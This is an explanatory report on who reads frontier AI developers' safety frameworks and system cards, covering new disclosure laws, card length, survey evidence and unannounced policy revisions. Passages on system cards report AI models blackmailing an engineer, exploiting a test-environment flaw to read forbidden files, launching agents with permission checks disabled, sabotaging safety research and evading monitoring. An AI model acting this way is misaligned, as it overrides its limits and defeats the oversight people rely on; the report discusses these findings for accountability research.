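# Who reads and acts on frontier AI developers' safety disclosures

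## What developers publish and how it is meant to hold them to account

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them publish two kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a standing policy on how the company will look for severe risks in its models, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what it will do when it finds them. A system card, or model card, is published with a particular model and describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards the company added.

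Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have attached legal duties to these documents. Under the two American laws, which set almost no safety standard of their own, a large developer writes and publishes its own standard and must then keep to it. How well this works therefore depends heavily on someone outside the company reading what it publishes and acting on it.

### The two documents

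Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) sets out what such a document should contain, borrowing from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer should identify risks, including ones nobody has listed yet. It should decide how much risk it will accept and choose measurable signs that a model is getting close to that level. It should commit to countermeasures, from security against theft of the model to filters against misuse. It should also name who inside the company decides, and who checks the decision. Existing frameworks cover some of these elements better than others.

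Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. Readers can learn from a model's system card whether it has reached one. OpenAI, for instance, promises in its framework that major releases will come with the scope of testing, the results for each category of risk it tracks, and the reasoning behind the decision to release. Google DeepMind's framework lists the capabilities it tracks but, as Stelling and colleagues read it, does not commit the company to publishing system cards.

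Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a developer's safety policy and system card work together. The company's policy at the time set a threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. The system card reported a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released the model under the stronger safeguards. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says other companies made similar choices that year.

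The policy and the card are of little use without each other, because the policy sets the threshold and the card reports the test result to compare with it. Even with both, a reader could not tell whether a score of 63% crossed the threshold, because the policy named no score at which help becomes "significant" and the company made that judgment itself.

### From promise to duty

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published their first frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish one, with no penalty for failing to do so. Stelling and colleagues found twelve companies with published frameworks. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write parts of it into law.

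California acted first among American states with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. The legislature's reason, given in the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), was that the major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch", with transparency as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability". Another analysis for the Assembly records that an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers follow their own safety protocols. The auditors would have been the only readers the law guaranteed, but the legislature removed the audits, as Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025)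 point out in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version as closer to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced models, and a Code of Practice gives them one accepted way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must prove compliance by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

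| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | The same, plus a state list of registered developers | Summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, where necessary |
| Officials only | Summaries of risk from in-house use, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Unredacted framework; full model report; incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
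| Who enforces | Attorney General only | Attorney General; a new state office for registration | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main American duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their frameworks must cover ten topics, including thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company. The transparency report includes routine facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. In both states a system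 card containing this information satisfies the law, so the statutes largely adopt the document that companies were already producing. The developer decides how long a "summary" is. It may also black out trade secrets or security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and reports that the two states require identical, though the wording differs slightly. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. It is unclear whether a court would treat that difference as meaningful. The larger difference is that New York is setting up an office inside its Department of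 Financial Services that can write further rules, including new publication requirements.

The European arrangement gives officials more information than it gives the public. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety and Security Chapter*, a signatory gives the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it internally. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. The public gets a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets incident reporting deadlines according to the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

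Ordinary citizens cannot sue under either state's disclosure rules, but they can send an incident report to the state. In Europe, they can file a complaint with the AI Office, which since August 2026 has also had a channel for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on other firms' models (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### The disclosure chain

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared American disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to reports of toxic emissions, to find out why only some changed companies' behaviour. They concluded that disclosure works when information reaches people in a form they understand and in time to use it in decisions they already make. Those people must then choose differently, and companies must notice and find it worthwhile to improve.

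Safety disclosures are meant to hold frontier AI developers to account in five steps. The developer publishes a disclosure, someone reads it and judges it, someone acts on that judgement, and the developer changes its conduct. Each step can fail for its own reasons.

Some safety information never becomes public because it stays inside the company or goes only to officials. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. A model that a company uses only in-house therefore needs no public report, however capable it is. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risk assessments, but these are exempt from the public records law.

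The laws mostly assume that someone will read what developers disclose. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers submit, but it does not require any official to read the frameworks or system cards on developers' websites. California's Attorney General did announce plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease and colleagues. Officials in Brussels do receive the documents, but the evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A confidential channel also does not guarantee that officials hear about incidents first. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the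 break-in from a company blog post, 高 reported.

The frameworks often lack a specific standard against which readers can judge a developer. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, put one threshold at a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". Outsiders could have argued about whether a model had doubled the pace of research, but it is hard to see how they would test the newer wording. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks also use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without conditions that would show when a company had exceeded those limits.

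A customer who finds a disclosure seriously inadequate can take their business elsewhere, and a journalist can publish a story. Under the two state laws, only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework, so everyone else has to persuade that office to act or find another law to use. The Attorney General would also have difficulty bringing a case. Both states penalise developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues observe of SB 53 that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that wrote that it "may consider" a pause has not broken its word by continuing without one.

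The last step is the developer's response, and it is easier for a developer to change the document than its conduct. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Because the law penalizes developers for breaking their own commitments, it gives them some reason to commit to less. xAI had already weakened its framework before the law existed. In the February 2025 version, xAI committed to letting outside experts attack its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications.

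### Learning or accountability

A document can do some good even if nobody outside the company reads it. Staff who must write down a threshold have to agree on one, and a company that expects scrutiny may test more carefully. Stelling and colleagues similarly distinguish two functions of a framework. It can support internal learning, as a record of current practice that the company revises as it finds out what works, or outside accountability, by giving regulators, investors and the public specific commitments to check.

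Learning and accountability call for different kinds of drafting. Loose wording and postponed decisions are sensible for learning, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work, and a fixed threshold can put a careful company at a disadvantage when its rivals press ahead. But they weaken accountability, because outsiders can't predict what the company will do or show afterwards that it departed from its framework. Stelling and colleagues take no side on which function frameworks ought to serve, but they judge that current ones are better suited to learning, whereas legislators have assumed they serve accountability. This mismatch seems a more basic problem than any missing detail, because a longer framework written in the same conditional language would be no easier to enforce.

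### What counts as evidence of use

No frontier developer appears to publish figures on how many people open its framework or system cards, and neither state's statute requires them to. Page views would prove little, because many people open a long PDF and close it without reading it. Evidence of reading has to come from what readers produce, such as citations, letters to the company, grades, contract terms and legal complaints.

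These traces vary in how strongly they show that someone read a document. A citation may come from someone who saw only a news story about it. A quotation from deep inside the document is better evidence, and Stelling and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence of this kind. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 judgements. This shows that they read the documents, but not whether any company did anything differently as a result.

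It helps to distinguish whether a disclosure was cited, whether someone acted on it, and whether it changed the company's conduct. Suppose a newspaper reports that a system card omits a test the company's framework promised. The newspaper has cited the card. If a state senator then writes to the company demanding the result, the senator has acted on the disclosure. If the company runs the test before its next release, and there is reason to think it did so because of the letter, the disclosure has changed its conduct. If the company merely deletes the promise from its framework, the senator has got a response but has not made anything safer.

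Official action is especially hard to place on this scale. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. Those requests are action, but they do not show that anyone had read a framework first. A bank that quietly drops a supplier after studying its system card leaves no trace, and neither does an official who raises a concern by telephone. In January 2027, California will begin publishing yearly reports on the safety incidents its officials have reviewed, and New York will do the same a year later. Both states will anonymise and aggregate the incidents, so outsiders will not be able to match an incident to the promises of the company that had it.

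## Whether length and technical difficulty defeat outside readers

Anthropic's system cards are about five times as long as they were in early 2025. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, a post on his software blog, put the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at 120 pages. He called that nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February, which must therefore have had a little over 40. In April 2026 the card for Claude Mythos Preview had 244 pages, according to *Overview*, an online guide to it, and the card for Claude Opus 4.7 had 232. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter reviews most major releases, gives 319 pages for the June card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September and is a third shorter, at 212 pages. (Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable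 is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users.)

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, is a web page without page numbers. It has about 248,000 characters, including appendices that OpenAI added over the following weeks, and would fill roughly 134 pages in Anthropic's layout. The Fable 5.1 card has about 392,000 characters.

A determined reader can get through this much text. Judging the results is harder, and so is comparing them between companies.

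### What fills the pages

Much of a system card has little to do with severe risk. The contents list of the Fable 5.1 card gives this breakdown:

| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy (chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, alignment risk) | 31 | 15% |
| Cyberattack capabilities and safeguards | 14 | 7% |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | 18 | 8% |
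| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 13 | 6% |
| Alignment (whether the model deceives, cheats or evades oversight) | 49 | 23% |
| Model welfare (whether the model might have interests of its own) | 27 | 13% |
| General capabilities | 40 | 19% |
| Summary, contents, introduction, appendix | 20 | 9% |

The first two rows come to 45 pages, about a fifth of the card. Someone worried about models escaping human control would also read the alignment chapter, which brings the total to 94. General capabilities and model welfare together take up 67 pages, more than the chapters on weapons, automated research and hacking.

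Readers also have more than the card to read. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm by a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", but it covered the subject in only about three pages and referred readers to a separate risk report from August. Similarly, in April it published a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the same day as the Mythos Preview card.

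The text can also change after release. OpenAI rewrote parts of the alignment section in Astra's card six days after releasing the model, partly to explain the limits of its tests more fully, and two weeks later it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions. Anyone who read the card on launch day would have had to notice the change log and go back to see the revisions.

### How long it takes to read them

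The Fable 5.1 card is about 64,000 words long, at roughly 300 words a page. If a reader manages 240 words a minute on ordinary prose and half that on technical material, the whole card takes about four and a half hours at the faster speed and nearly nine at the slower. The 45 pages on weapons, automated research and cyberattacks take less than two hours even at the slower speed.

Anthropic published at least eight cards between 7 April and 9 November 2026, or about one a month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and the one for Claude Opus 5 came out 24 days apart. If Anthropic published twelve cards a year, each as long as the one for Fable 5.1, a slow and careful reader would need about 106 hours to read them all. If two more developers published as much, the total would be about 320 hours, or eight working weeks. That is probably too high, because OpenAI's card is shorter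 and cards for successive models repeat a good deal. Reading only the roughly 45 pages on those severe risks in each card would take about 68 hours a year.

The volume of material explains why the general public doesn't read system cards, since hardly anyone will do so in their spare time. But volume is a poor excuse for a regulator, because reading them is a small part of one person's job and the European AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people.

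Timing is a more serious problem. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that fuller safety results would come in the system card at launch, and it published the card the day it released the model, so outsiders had no time to respond before the model was widely available. Even a 20-page card would have come too late to affect the launch. Mythos Preview was a partial exception. Anthropic published its card without putting the model on general sale, and a model of that class, Fable 5, became widely available nine weeks later. Usually, though, outside readers can influence only what the company does next, and at Anthropic's pace the next card is about a month away.

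### What a reader must know to judge one result

Readers can need a lot of technical knowledge to understand a single finding, such as Anthropic's conclusion about biological weapons in the Fable 5.1 card. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of this kind. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

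Part of the evidence was a test of modelling and designing RNA sequences. To interpret the score, a reader has to know how RNA design relates to weapons, whether the comparison with humans was fair, and how much the score depends on the computing power the model gets.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong within a week, addressed the last two points. The human participants were to spend no more than two or three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A million tokens cost $50, while the reviewers valued a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, though those prices alone give a ratio of six to fifteen. Models often do better on hard tasks when given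 more resources, so the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. A reader needs to know something about both laboratory salaries and the behaviour of language models to notice this.

A legislative aide could ask about the reviewers' other complaints without knowing any biology. The decision rested mostly on human-run tests in which fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Outside groups had examined the model for some other risks, such as its ability to automate AI research, but Anthropic disclosed no such check for chemical and biological risks. The reviewers still agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2.

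Even expert readers cannot answer every question a disclosure raises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted the equivalent results from Anthropic's November card. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model did not reach CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. A virologist could not have told him, because the answer depends on a decision Anthropic has not made. Some apparent technical difficulty comes from missing decisions of this kind, as with the 63% score for Claude Opus 4.

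### No common format

Anthropic and OpenAI published their September cards two days apart, and each reported its strongest hacking capabilities yet. OpenAI's main finding was that Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its own Preparedness Framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic's main finding was that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat its predecessor across the company's internal tests. Readers could not tell from these main findings which model was the more dangerous hacker, because the companies used different measures.

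Comparing a company's new model with its older ones is also difficult. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its tests and grading methods change. Where it prints older models' scores beside the new one's, those scores may come from later versions of the older models and differ from what it published at launch. Anthropic notes that some of its biology and chemistry scores differ from those in the Opus 5 card, published five weeks earlier, because it had since changed the tests or the grading. These changes are reasonable, since a test that every model passes is useless, but they mean that an outsider can't simply plot a trend from the scores in a dozen cards.

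The American laws do not fix this problem, because developers can still choose their own tests, scales and layout. More detailed cards would not fix it either, and might make it worse by adding more numbers that only one company reports. Comparison would be easier if every developer ran a few common tests in the same way.

### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how different audiences see AI transparency. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 400 people: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products), and 56 policymakers, including policy advisers. Most users and builders came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and most policymakers came through personal contacts and referrals.

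In the survey, 28% of users said current transparency practices reflect their needs "very well", compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Respondents also rated the importance of 13 features, from source citations to independent audits, and said whether the AI tool they used offered each one. All three groups considered the features similarly important, but users were much less likely than builders or policymakers to think they were available.

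Only 29% of users knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers, so the length of a system card makes no difference to most users. Users who did know of system cards rated them less useful than builders did, at 69 out of 100 compared with 80.

Given a scenario in which they asked a chatbot about health, 74% of users put sources among the three features they would find most useful, 44% chose a statement of what the system should not be used for, and only 4% chose independent audits. These priorities are sensible for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but a system card can hardly meet them because it describes a model in general, not a particular answer.

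Smith and colleagues did not test whether people could understand a system card or ask whether they had acted on one. The question behind the 28% covered transparency in general, including labels on AI-generated content and privacy policies, so the figure does not measure views on safety disclosures alone. "Aware of or have used" also groups people who have only heard the term with people who have read many cards. The 56 policymakers, many of them from the researchers' own networks, probably know more about AI than the average legislator. The survey supports the more modest conclusion that system cards reach people who work on AI far more than people who only use it.

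### The case for long cards

Some of the length comes from companies admitting problems that a shorter, more flattering document would leave out. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that an outside tester had seen it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic also reported that its monitoring had caught very rare cases of the model starting other AI agents with their permission checks switched off.

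Specialists usually ask for more detail. The LessWrong reviewers could criticise the RNA test only because Anthropic had disclosed the model's budget, and they also wanted to see how the score changed with more computing power. An interested amateur can also find details in a long card. Willison, who called the Claude 4 card "so much fun", found a test in its 120 pages in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs.

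Developers also publish short versions. The Fable 5.1 card opens with a four-page summary, and OpenAI published its seven main points about Astra as a separate *Safety overview*. One of those points, that Astra has become harder to monitor, is unfavourable to OpenAI. Still, the company decides what its summary emphasises. The *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It highlighted a result from British government testers, who found the new model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic had disclosed this and other declines but, in Simula's words, "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

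Independent reviewers can correct that emphasis. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, another of Mowshowitz's reviews on Don't Worry About the Vase, covers the 212-page card in about 4,500 words. But he also leaves things out. He concentrates on what has changed since the last model, and he wrote of the 319-page card that at some point you have to skip parts of it. If a few such reviewers do most of the close reading, which findings reach everyone else depends on what interests those reviewers.

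On balance, there is a good case for long cards if the summary includes the worst results and the main text lets specialists check them. Cutting the cards to 40 pages would save readers a few hours but remove much of what specialists use.

### Models as readers and as authors

A language model can now read a whole system card in a minute or two, which largely removes the obstacle of length. Someone can give a model the last six cards and ask which safety results got worse, with page numbers. Mowshowitz also advises readers who get confused to ask a model, which can explain specialist topics, such as what RNA design is for and why a token budget matters, as many times as the reader needs.

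Using a language model to read a disclosure does not help with undefined thresholds or with tests that each company runs differently. Readers also cannot use one to recover information the developer left out.

Mowshowitz suggests using Fable, Opus or Sol. The first two are Anthropic's and the third is OpenAI's, so the reader would be asking a company's product to explain that company's safety record, or a competitor's. The answer won't necessarily be biased, and a reader can put the same question to models from several developers and check the quotations against the original text. Asking a model without giving it the document or a web search would be a worse mistake, because the training data for Fable 5.1, for example, stops in June 2026 and doesn't cover its own September card.

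Models are also starting to take part in producing the cards. The alignment chapter of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, for example, contains a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". A larger role could improve the cards, because a model can go through far more test transcripts than a safety team can. It would also weaken the argument that length shows candour, because a page that a model drafted in seconds is much weaker evidence that the company looked into the subject than a page that took an engineer a day to write. The most dangerous period may be when busy staff trust the drafts enough to stop checking every line, before the drafts are reliable enough to justify that trust.

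The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. Nothing suggests that an AI made the mistake, but a model summarising the card on the first day could not have told from the text that the quotation was misattributed. If one model drafts a card and another condenses it for the public, such an error could reach readers without any person having checked the quotation against the original transcript.

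## What a careful reader still cannot find out

Someone who reads every framework and system card in full will still have trouble answering some basic questions, such as whether a company has quietly dropped a promise or how long an outside tester had with a model. Dropped promises are easier to detect, because the old and new texts are usually both public and a patient reader can compare them. But readers can't find facts in these documents that the company never published.

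### Changes that companies do not announce

A developer that revises its framework usually publishes some account of the changes, such as a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a copy with every edit marked). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of the change a reader could learn from that account alone.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, seven of which had more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, meaning statements that the company will, intends to or may do something. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds (for example, by replacing "will" with "may"), what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Edits such as renumbering a section did not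 count as material.

Each material change then went into one of three groups. It was "announced" if the account would tell a reader that this commitment had changed in this direction, "partially announced" if the account named the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance, and "silent" if the account did not identify it at all. Zhu calculated two rates:

- Strict silent revision rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
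- Lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Companies published an account of their changes for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share unannounced is therefore 64% (252 of 392) under the strict rate, which includes partial announcements, and 30% (118 of 392) under the lenient rate, which excludes them. The other four pairs all belonged to xAI, which made 88 material changes and published no account of any of them.

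Across all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or moved to another document 230 of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed. They also added 173 new ones. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make clear which way it had moved. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the staff who write changelogs may be more interested in what is new.

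Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 was the largest revision in the study. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic openly dropped the unilateral form of that promise and explained why at length. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) also listed greater transparency and accountability among the aims of the update.

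Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision. In an account of about 14,000 words, Anthropic did not mention 27 of them and only partially announced another 31, so 67% were not fully announced. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no threshold yet. Nor did it mention that it had moved its plans for independent security audits to a separate compliance document, in less specific wording. One change was partially announced when Anthropic said it would publish risk reports every three to six months but did not say it had dropped the requirement to assess a model fully after a fourfold rise in "effective compute". This measure combines computing power with better training methods.

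These figures are less exact than they look. Zhu wrote the coding rules and was the only human to apply them. All the other coders were versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, and Anthropic's policy supplied two of the twelve pairs. When two of these models sorted a sample into announced, partially announced and silent, their agreement with Zhu was only about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49%. There is also no comparable figure for another industry. Companies clearly leave much out of their accounts, but eight accounts are too few to predict how much the next one will omit.

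A reader who compares the full texts can find these changes, as Zhu did, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps a log of them. But Zhu had to get fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not find three known versions anywhere. Nine times, a company replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but by late March 2025 Meta had changed its framework to no longer cover models that merely matched the existing frontier, while still calling it version 1.1.

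### Why a duty to justify changes does not produce a list

Zhu argues that a general statement is enough to satisfy both SB 53's duty to justify a material change and the European Code's duty to provide a changelog. Microsoft's changelog for February 2026 lists "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve months. The entry gives a reason but omits that the discussions could now be half as frequent. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability thresholds in the revision that removed the "2x" figure from its threshold for AI research.

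A company can honestly justify a revision without listing its edits, because one reason can cover dozens of them. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, and length in words made less difference. Eight accounts are weak evidence for either pattern. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. These are too few revisions to show that the law made the accounts worse, but there is no sign of improvement.

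Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A redline would do most of this, though readers would still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its other revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and the redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries of that revision omitted two of the five by the strict measure.

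### Thresholds without numbers and tests without conditions

Under the framework xAI used until June 2026, it would accept a model for deployment if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This standard was lenient, but a reader with the model's score could check whether xAI had met it. The June version gives no number and refers instead to risk acceptance criteria "incorporating a margin of security," so only xAI can say whether a model meets them.

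Even a published score means little without the conditions of the test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Their checklist came from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria, all of which a report must meet before an outsider can properly scrutinise its results. The standard is demanding and did not exist when the companies wrote the reports, but seven of its criteria went entirely unmet in all three. None of the reports included a sample question, full details of how testers had tried to draw out the model's best performance, or a statement of what result would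 have proved its conclusion wrong.

A reader of OpenAI's results could wrongly conclude that o3 was no better than the older o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, because both scored 59% on a test of that skill. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, but did not explain how this might affect the result. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

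Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the other three. For Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but published none of the questions, so readers could not tell whether they tested recall or planning.

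Results outside biology have similar gaps. A company might report that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that to check this figure, an outsider needs the requests, the exact model version, the scoring rules and the method of judging answers. Companies typically withhold the requests and omit the instructions they gave raters.

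### Missing details about outside evaluators

Companies often cite outside testing as a reason to trust their results. How much trust that testing deserves depends on who did it, who paid them, what they could see and how long they had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) looked for this information in 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. It scored each topic 0 if missing, 1 if covered minimally and 2 if covered fully.

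| Information in the report | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Their access, computing power and time | 0.35 |
| How the company chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any details of access or resources, and only three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. Even those three mostly described the people who provided human comparison scores, not the evaluators. No report covered what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

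Staufer and colleagues scored whether reports included the information, not how good the testing was, and their sample predates the new laws. SB 53 now requires a summary of outside evaluators' involvement, but a company could probably write one without giving the evaluators' hours or terms. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time, and a tester who finds nothing in two days has shown much less than one who finds nothing in two months.

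METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is unusually open about the terms of its work with developers, so readers can take them into account. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any company could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR noted a removal only if it thought the detail highly relevant to its conclusions. METR itself left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. The companies had no veto over the final report, though METR had needed approval for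 some earlier reports.

### Redactions and omissions

METR has also been able to check what a company redacted. In *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic assessed whether that model might act on its own in ways that led to a catastrophe. The public version had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read the full text and judged, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that publishing the redacted passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

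METR objected mainly to the evidence and reasoning in the report itself. Anthropic relied mostly on a small staff survey to show the limits of what the model could do on its own, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch new abilities. Anthropic also never said what kind or rate of misbehaviour would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous hidden goals.

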